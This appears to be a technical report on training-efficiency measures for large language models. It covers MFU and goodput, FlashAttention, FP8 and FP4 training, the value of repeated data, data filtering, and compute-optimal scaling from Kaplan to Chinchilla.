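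Some developers place successive groups of layers on different chips, as in an assembly line. The later chips are idle when a batch begins, and the earlier ones are idle when it ends. With p groups of layers and a batch cut into m pieces, the fraction of time chips are idle is (p − 1)/(p + m − 1), according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*. With eight groups and eight pieces, chips are idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%, though very small pieces make each multiplication less efficient.

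MFU measures efficiency while a cluster is working, but large clusters often break down. Engineers save a checkpoint of the model at intervals, and after a failure they restart from the last one and repeat the lost steps. Goodput is the share of a run's time spent on progress that isn't lost. Microsoft AI calculates it as the ideal duration of a run divided by the actual duration, and reports 90% for MAI-Base-1's pretraining. The other 10% came to 51 hours, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours, or 4.2 million chip-hours.

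| Lost time in MAI-Base-1's pretraining | Hours |
|---|---|
| Running below the usual MFU | 18 |
| Not training at all | 14 |
| Repeating steps after a failure | 6.5 |
| Remainder | 12.5 |

The largest loss came from slower steps, which are easy to miss because the run never stopped. Saving checkpoints, a degraded network, a shortage of memory and changes in the health of the hardware all slowed the steps. Microsoft AI treats such a slowdown as an incident even if nothing has crashed.

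The Next Web's *AI training efficiency* defines goodput differently, as the product of three shares: the share of time the cluster is available, the share of time not lost to checkpoints and repeated steps, and MFU. By that definition, MAI-Base-1 would score about 18%. Microsoft AI's figure is 90% because it counts only drops below its normal MFU as losses.

### More operations in less time

FlashAttention, introduced by Dao, Fu and colleagues in 2022, is the best-known case in which extra arithmetic makes training faster. Attention compares tokens with one another, producing a square table of scores. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, as in MAI-Base-1's pretraining, the table has 268 million entries and takes 537 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. Each layer has dozens of these tables. Older software wrote the table to the chip's main memory, then read it back to turn the scores into weights that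 sum to 1. It then wrote out the weights and read them again to compute a weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

FlashAttention divides the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. It works through the blocks, keeping the largest score so far and a running total, and rescales the total whenever it finds a larger score. The result is mathematically identical to that of ordinary attention, but the full table never reaches main memory. FlashAttention recalculates the scores block by block for the backward pass instead of storing them.

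In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion FLOPs for FlashAttention and 66.6 billion for standard attention. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Judged by the number of operations performed, FlashAttention would be 13% worse, although it ran almost six times as fast. The usual 6ND count leaves out recomputation, so it would be the same for both methods.

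Engineers also recompute whole layers to save memory, which can raise the work from 6N operations per token to about 8N. Hardware FLOPs utilisation includes this repeated work, so such a run with an MFU of 30% would have a hardware utilisation of 40%. A wider gap between the two measures means that recomputation makes up more of the run's work.

Whether recomputation slows a run depends on how else the memory can be used. Microsoft AI gained 3% in speed on one version of its model by finding memory elsewhere and switching off some recomputation. But *ISLA* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts physical quantities such as the airflow around a car, reports that recomputing some results shortened each step from 0.65 to 0.56 seconds and cut peak memory from 120.5 to 83.3 gibibytes. The steps were probably shorter because the chip could recalculate the results faster than it could store and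 fetch them.

### The same operations in fewer bits

Low-precision training makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Format names such as E4M3 give the number of bits in each part, here 4 for the exponent and 3 for the fraction. Using fewer bits reduces the amount of data to move and lets more arithmetic circuits fit on a chip. On a GB200, peak speed doubles from 16 bits to 8, and doubles again from 8 to 4.

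| Format | Bits | Largest value | Steps between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 8 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 8 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The narrow range is a problem because many numbers in training are tiny. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.002, so a matrix with no entry above 0.0009 would round to all zeros. Training software therefore multiplies the matrix by a scaling factor, here about 500,000, to bring its largest entry close to 448, and divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. Finding the largest entry takes an extra pass over the data, so Microsoft AI sets the factor from the largest values in the previous 1,024 steps. One unusually large entry can still make the factor so small that the rest of the matrix rounds to zero. DeepSeek dealt with this in its V3 model by giving each small group of numbers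 its own factor.

Microsoft AI uses FP8 for only part of the training computation. The forward pass runs in E4M3, and the error signal travels back through the layers in E5M2, which has a wider range. The gradient for each parameter stays in 16 bits, with sums in 32 bits, and a few sensitive pieces such as the output layer stay in 32 bits. The matrix products for the forward pass, the error signal and the parameter gradients take equal numbers of FLOPs. If FP8 doubles the speed of the first two, all three together take two thirds of the former time, so the arithmetic runs at most 1.5 times as fast.

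DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) says that training in FP8 instead of 16-bit raised the loss by less than 0.25% in tests on two smaller models. A rough estimate from the scaling law for Microsoft's later model MAI-Base-2, which Bu and colleagues reprint, is that a loss 0.25% higher at 10²⁴ FLOPs is equivalent to wasting about 6% of the compute. The change to FP8 would then have a compute multiplier (the operations or time the old recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by what the new recipe needs) of 0.94 in operations and as much as 1.4 in time.

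FP4 can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format in which every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor and the whole matrix has a 32-bit one. Nvidia also rounded gradients up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. For example, 1.1 becomes 1.5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average is still 1.1. Nvidia kept a minority of the layers in higher precision.

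With this recipe, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run for most of the training and ended about 1.5% higher, but the two models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On Microsoft's curve at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a 1.5% penalty wastes about a third of the compute, which would cancel much of the gain from running twice as fast as FP8. Nvidia found that switching to 16-bit numbers for roughly the last fifth of training cut the penalty to about 0.5%, which wastes about an eighth of the compute. It chose FP4 for the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family, announced in December 2025 for release in 2026. Because the same percentage penalty wastes a larger share of the compute in larger runs, the penalty has to shrink with scale for FP4 to keep its advantage.

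### Why results in hours do not transfer

Researchers who count operations reply that training time depends on the hardware and the engineers' skill as well as the method. FP4 is fast only on chips with circuits for it, which the H100 lacks. Microsoft AI raised the MFU for one version of its model from 18% to 22% by improving how its software handled network transfers, attention and memory. The training method stayed the same, but it would have appeared over a fifth faster if measured by time. Microsoft AI also deliberately accepts a lower MFU to make its runs repeatable down to the last bit, so that engineers can trace faults.

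Dehghani and colleagues, who helped discredit FLOPs as a stand-in for speed, raise similar doubts about training time. Like Microsoft AI, they worry that widely used methods get faster software than new ones. Researchers can also make a method look fast by tuning it for early progress. In one example, an image model whose learning rate fell early was ahead at first but ended well behind the same model on a longer schedule. Such tuning distorts comparisons in FLOPs just as much, so it is a reason to compare methods at the loss a developer wants rather than a reason to prefer FLOPs.

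They also found that most cost measures agree within one family of models, and that serious disagreements arise between different designs. In one family, changing how finely an image model divides its pictures cut the FLOPs by a factor of 84 and the time by a factor of 65. This limits the objection to FLOPs, since a developer who tests a new data mixture on an unchanged model can count them and lose almost no information about cost.

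McLeish and colleagues point out that another laboratory can compare model shapes by training time without repeating the full training runs. It can reuse the published losses, time a few steps of each shape on its own chips, and refit the curve of loss against hours. The operation counts also carry over from one laboratory to another.

### Microsoft's two multipliers

Microsoft AI works in this way. It normally calculates the multiplier of a change on FLOPs, and turns to training time when it has to decide what to run on its existing software. If the baseline's utilisation doesn't vary much with model size, the two are related by

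multiplier on time = multiplier on FLOPs × (new MFU ÷ old MFU)

Microsoft AI tested two alternative layouts on its ladder, both with mixture-of-experts sub-networks in every layer. They did much worse when the team measured them in time. The last column here is the ratio of the two multipliers.

| Alternative layout | Multiplier on FLOPs | Multiplier on time | Implied relative MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
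| Sub-networks in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| The same, with one that every token uses | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The second alternative needs slightly fewer operations to reach the same loss, but the old recipe would get there in 18% less time. A laboratory with different chips, or with faster software for moving tokens between them, might reasonably choose the second alternative.

The order of the two tests also matters. When Microsoft AI moved from the third to the fourth version of its model, which had more and smaller sub-networks, efficiency in FLOPs rose from 1.40 to 1.69 times that of the second version, a gain of 21%. The new design also split the arithmetic into smaller matrix multiplications, so overhead on the host processors mattered more, and the MFU fell from 22% to 16%. The multiplier on time, calculated with the formula, was then 0.88, and a team that judged the change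 by training time would have dropped it. Faster attention software and cuts to the overhead later raised the MFU to 20% and the multiplier on time to 1.10.

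## The case for treating data as the scarce input

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, doubt that a developer with more compute can always find more text to train on. Counting operations and counting hours both rest on the assumption that this is possible. The paper cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. If both rates held for five years, developers would have about a thousand times as much compute and only 16% more text.

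If data were the scarce input, saving FLOPs would matter much less. A developer with spare chips and no unused text would accept a method that takes ten times the compute but needs half the text. Researchers who take this view try to get the lowest loss they can from a fixed amount of training text. They measure progress by data efficiency, the counterpart to the compute multiplier. If a new recipe reaches some loss with D tokens of text, and the old recipe would need D′ tokens to match it, the data efficiency is D′/D.

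A mild shortage already exists. Reflection collected 13.7 trillion unique tokens for Beam and trained it on 23.8 trillion, using each token an average of 1.73 times overall and 2.32 times for code. The shortage is much worse for small languages. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that filtering one web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian.

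### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest response to a shortage of data is to train on the same text for more than one pass, or epoch. Training a model with N parameters for R epochs on U unique tokens takes 6NRU FLOPs, so a second epoch takes as much compute as the first. Whether that compute is well spent depends on how much the model learns from the repeated text.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out. They assumed that text loses a constant fraction of its remaining value with each repetition, which gives an effective amount of data

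D′ = U + U × r* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/r*))

where r* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed ÷ unique tokens | Effective tokens ÷ unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.72 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |

Many developers took from this the rule that training for four epochs on the same data raises the loss very little compared with training on new data. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. Closing that small gap takes about 8% more compute, according to the loss curve that Wang and colleagues fitted for ordinary next-token models.

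A more serious flaw in the formula is that it can never predict harm from repetition. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. In the simplest version they count repeated tokens as fully useful and then add a penalty:

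L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The first three terms are the standard scaling law for model size and data. The last term grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. To test the recommendation of a more detailed version, they trained the model each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The losses here are the natural logarithms of the perplexities they report.

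| Formula behind the choice | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, repeats count as new text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended the opposite, putting most extra compute into epochs rather than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the underlying scaling law, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to another group's runs. That law explained only 71% of the variation among the team's own single-epoch runs. When the law is refitted to those runs, the two analyses agree.

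Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly where they could, instead of relying on fitted laws. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text and on fresh text, then compared the results. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after about 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24 epochs, which is five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300.

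They also found that most of the penalty from repeating data can be predicted from the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. If a model with 300 million parameters trains for four epochs on 6 billion unique tokens, this ratio is 3/20, and the fit gives a penalty of about 0.003 bits per byte. If it processes the same 24 billion tokens in total as sixteen epochs of 1.5 billion, the ratio is 15/5 and the penalty is about 0.066.

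The number of unique tokens per parameter explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition worse than small ones. When every model was trained on the same text, larger models had fewer unique tokens per parameter, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. The best number barely changes if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model's size.

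Chai and Xiong's results are less reassuring than the old rule about adding compute when the amount of text is fixed. With 500 million unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Beyond that, more compute raises the predicted loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. But Lovelace and colleagues were still lowering the loss on the same amount of text at nearly eight times that compute, using the 2.2-billion-parameter model. Chai and Xiong didn't train models that large relative to their data, and the two groups used different text and optimizers, so the limit on useful compute probably depends on the training recipe as well as the text.

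Mixture-of-experts models, which most large developers now train, can repeat their training data fewer times than dense models before performance suffers. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types with the same number of active parameters. At 80 million active parameters, the dense models got noticeably worse at eight epochs and the mixture-of-experts models at four. By 32 epochs the dense models were ahead. The damage depended on total parameters, most of which are inactive on any given token but can still memorise text. Dropout, which also passed Microsoft AI's ladder tests, helped a lot, but no method fully made up for the lack of new text.

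### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed set of text and no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, so that it would be practical to train models far too large for the data. With the usual settings, training for too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

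The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the common setting of 0.1. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size, loss fell smoothly as models grew, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way.

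The second remedy was an ensemble. The researchers trained several models separately from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model overfits in its own way and picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any member. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already did better than 3.43. Members of an ensemble should overfit more than a model used alone. Their best settings used about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as the best settings for a single model.

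| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with epochs and size tuned | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The headline figure of 5.17 is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves, so the 3.75 from an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models is more reliable. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found gains of similar size. No one knows whether the gains would persist at ten trillion tokens.

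An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model, which would be a serious drawback in a product. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the ensemble generate text, then training a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The best single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. An ensemble of eight such models reached 3.32, and the new model, no larger than one member of the ensemble, reached 3.36.

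The ensemble takes so much computation to train that it makes sense only when text is scarce. If each of its five large models trained for 16 epochs, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, together they took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a billion-parameter model on 21 billion fresh tokens, a hundred times as much text as the ensemble used.

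Later work supports the part about weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. The higher setting also raised the loss of models trained only once on their text, so it helped only above a certain amount of compute, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 250 million tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried a different form of regularisation, random masking borrowed from diffusion models, and estimated that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

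### Making small test runs repeat their text

Repetition can also mislead developers who test changes on a scaling ladder of small models. A small model uses fewer tokens, so it may train on each document only once, while the full-size model will train on the best documents several times. A small, high-quality source then looks better in the tests than it will in the full-size run.

Reflection's remedy, which it calls data-limited subsampling, is to cut the text available to each model on the ladder in proportion to the number of training tokens. Beam trained on 8.44 trillion tokens of code from a pool of 3.65 trillion. A test run a hundredth as long would train on 84 billion tokens of code, so Reflection would shrink the pool to 36.5 billion. The test model would then see its code 2.32 times, as Beam did.

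In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the best proportions for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. A test with a sixteenth of the total tokens but all the articles missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the articles to a sixteenth, the error was 10 points. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, cutting the articles raised the error from 25 to 55 points.

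Zhou and colleagues shortened the run without changing the model's size, while Reflection's ladder changes both. Chai and Xiong's results give some reason to expect the method to work on the ladder too. They found that the best number of epochs hardly depends on model size when unique tokens per parameter are held constant. Reflection's ladder meets this condition because it holds both tokens per parameter and the number of epochs constant.

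### Filtering as a way to save compute

Training on a token takes 6N FLOPs whether it comes from a textbook or a page of spam. A developer with more text than it can train on can therefore save compute by dropping the worst of it. The usual method is to have people or a strong language model judge a sample of documents, train a small classifier to predict those judgements, score the whole collection with it and keep the documents that score well. To test the filter, the developer trains one copy of a model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, using equal FLOPs, and compares their loss on separate text or their benchmark scores.

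Reflection's pipeline discarded most of the general English web text it started with. Removing duplicates cut about 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion, simple rules about things like document length left 15 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. The rules need to be chosen carefully, because Reflection found that a widely used set would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final mixture.

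Reflection built its main English classifier from several hundred thousand documents that a language model had labeled as worth keeping or not. It then sorted web text into twenty tiers with the classifier and trained a ladder of models, sampling the higher tiers more often. On general web text, these tiers had an average compute multiplier of 1.35 over tiers from the classifier behind DCLM, a well-known open dataset, though only the ranking of the documents differed. Few of the changes to model design that developers report have a multiplier that large.

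Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to single tokens in *Rho-1*. They trained a reference model on a small amount of high-quality text. For each token of the main text, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model being trained. A large difference suggests that the model can still learn the token, while a high loss in both models probably means that the token is noise. They trained only on the tokens with the largest differences, which were roughly 60% of all tokens for the smaller of their two models. When they used this method to further train existing models on mathematical web text, the models reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times sooner.

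The saving per step is much smaller than the share of tokens dropped. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, so the model must still process the dropped tokens. Scoring also takes a forward pass of the reference model, which adds a third to the FLOPs if that model is as large as the one being trained. *Collider* (2025), which presents a training system for this kind of selection, removes the dropped tokens from the backward pass in every layer and reports up to 22% less training time when 40% of tokens are dropped. The best results for token selection come from further training of small models on mathematics, which is weak evidence for pretraining from scratch. Reflection's filters work on whole documents rather than individual tokens.

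### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much such work on data has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published open model recipe and a public dataset typical of that year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer, learning rate and other settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection from the whole web, filtered with a classifier.

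Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing losses would have been unfair because each dataset resembles some test texts more than others. To reduce the noise, they trained several copies of some models.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from 2019 to 2025 data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from 2019 to 2025 model recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The sum of a fixed effect for the dataset and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were nearly independent. A developer could therefore get most of the gain from either change without making the other.

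Patel and Han give several reasons why this may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a lot, while a large model may be able to learn from good text even when it is mixed with poor text. Much of the research on models was meant to keep large runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or slowing down badly, rather than to save FLOPs at small scale. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs has none of those problems, so FlashAttention, for example, would show no gain in this comparison. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a large run, especially since developers often train models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal to make them cheaper to use.

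That last reason is the most important, because the experiment was too small to show what happens when filtering leaves too little text. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs would train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Even the 2019 dataset is larger than that, so the model would not have to repeat any text. The benchmarks may also overstate the quality of the newer datasets, since some filters select for text that raises benchmark scores. The result is good evidence that better data saves a lot of compute in small runs, but it is little evidence about a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

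Patel and Han also worry that training text may run short, because the internet is finite and developers can filter it only so many times. Synthetic text, which language models write, may fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this.

### Strict filtering forces repetition

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the training tokens but leaves fewer of them, so a long run has to repeat them more. How strict the filter should be therefore depends on the amount of training compute.

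*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested filtering on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers made five filtered versions of the sample. One standard set of filters, RefinedWeb, kept 13% of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for as many epochs as seemed useful. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best results with the most compute, reaching a loss of 3.37 with a billion-parameter model. A model with 15 million parameters never got to that point, however long it trained.

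Large models even learned from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. A shuffled sentence about Paris still has "France" and "Paris" close together, which may be enough to teach the model something.

The crossing point rose quickly with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion. They estimated that training on all of it would beat training on text chosen by the RefinedWeb filters at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest run so far. The extrapolation is long and covers only dense models. They also tried only weight decay values between 0.1 and 0.5, well below the 3.2 that Kim and colleagues found best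 for a large model on 200 million tokens. A filtered version has less text than the full sample, so a run of the same length repeats it more, and stronger weight decay would probably have helped the filtered versions most and raised the crossing point.

For any run a developer could afford today, then, some filtering still helps. Jha and colleagues found that one pass through unfiltered web text beat 32 passes through strictly filtered text, but they expected a moderately strict filter to beat both. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training only on the top tier of documents made benchmark results worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs. Keeping the lower tiers and giving the model a quality label for each document worked better at every budget, and the advantage grew with compute.

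Reflection saw the same trend on its ladder. The smallest models did best when trained on the top three of the twenty tiers of web text, and the largest did best with the top six. Since Beam's run would be much longer than any of the tests, Reflection kept the top nine tiers, 45% of the web text, and trained on the best documents about twice.

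## Dividing a compute budget between model size and training data

A developer with a fixed training budget of C FLOPs must choose how large to make the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOPs, so doubling N halves the number of tokens the developer can train on. A very small model soon stops learning much from extra text, while a very large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough. The compute-optimal size lies between the two, and for two years the most influential advice on choosing it was badly wrong. This section covers how to find that size when there is enough text that no training run has to repeat any.

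### Deriving the optimum

Researchers usually describe the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the floor. The term A/N^α is the loss caused by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss caused by its limited training. Researchers estimate the five constants from the final losses of many training runs.

To find the best size for a given budget, replace D with C/(6N):

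L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss by the same amount, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

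N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so model size and data grow at the same rate and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, more of any extra compute should go into size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Take a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, which DeepMind spent on its model Gopher. Then G is 0.1196, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and

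N = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 = 72 billion parameters

D = 9.6 × 10²² ÷ 72 billion = 1.33 trillion tokens

That is about 18 tokens per parameter. The same formula gives the loss for other divisions of the budget. The last column shows the share of the compute that the best division would save while reaching the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Compute wasted |
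|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.131 | 0.046 | 1.994 | 48% |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 0.103 | 0.059 | 1.979 | 16% |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 | 0% |
| 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 0.063 | 0.099 | 1.979 | 16% |
| 289 billion | 0.33 trillion | 0.050 | 0.127 | 1.994 | 49% |

A developer who misses the best model size by a factor of two wastes about a sixth of the compute budget. Loss changes little near the best size, so small mistakes do little harm, but the best size is hard to find. The losses at 36 and 72 billion parameters, for example, differ by only a quarter of a percent.

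### Kaplan's advice: spend it on size

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Nearly all the extra text should go into larger batches, because the best number of training steps grows only as C^0.03.

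They had noticed that large models need fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss. Each model also learns more and more slowly as it approaches its converged loss, the loss it would reach with unlimited training. They therefore advised developers to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the converged loss. Compared with the usual practice of stopping at about 2%, this reached a given loss with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

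Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws would eventually contradict each other. The recommended amount of text grew so slowly with budget that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what any model could reach with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's training budget was already close to that.

Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

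### Chinchilla and the isoFLOP curves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and training data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" began with the training curves. It trained each model size for four different training lengths and, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, noted which size had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

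"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also used isoFLOP curves, which have since become the most popular method. For each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, it trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. It then fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of model size, and the parabola's lowest point gave the best size for that budget. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

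Finally, they fitted the formula with E, A, B, α and β directly to all the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three estimates implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that the best model for Gopher's budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, with about the same compute as Gopher.

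| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much computation to run. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this model.

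Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher may not have come entirely from how its compute was divided. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might contain more of the test text, and they had also switched to a better optimizer. But the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues suggests that, with a better division alone, a run could have matched Gopher's loss using about half of Gopher's compute.

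### Why the two answers differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually during a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the loss was higher than it would have been in a short run with a schedule matched to its length.

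This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one suspected cause after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
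| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's team did not count the output layer in either model size or compute. This omits about 90% of the computation in Porian and colleagues' smallest models and about 10% in their largest. Small models therefore seem much smaller than they are, and the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

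The warm-up is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team made it 3,000 steps long for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before then, but had to keep going to complete the warm-up. As a result, the best number of tokens looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

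The fixed batch of about half a million tokens also hurt the small models' performance, since their best runs then lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate, and how long the optimizer averages past gradients separately for each model size. This brought the exponent to 0.50, even though they never lowered the learning rate during training. Lowering it reduces the loss but hardly changes the best division of compute.

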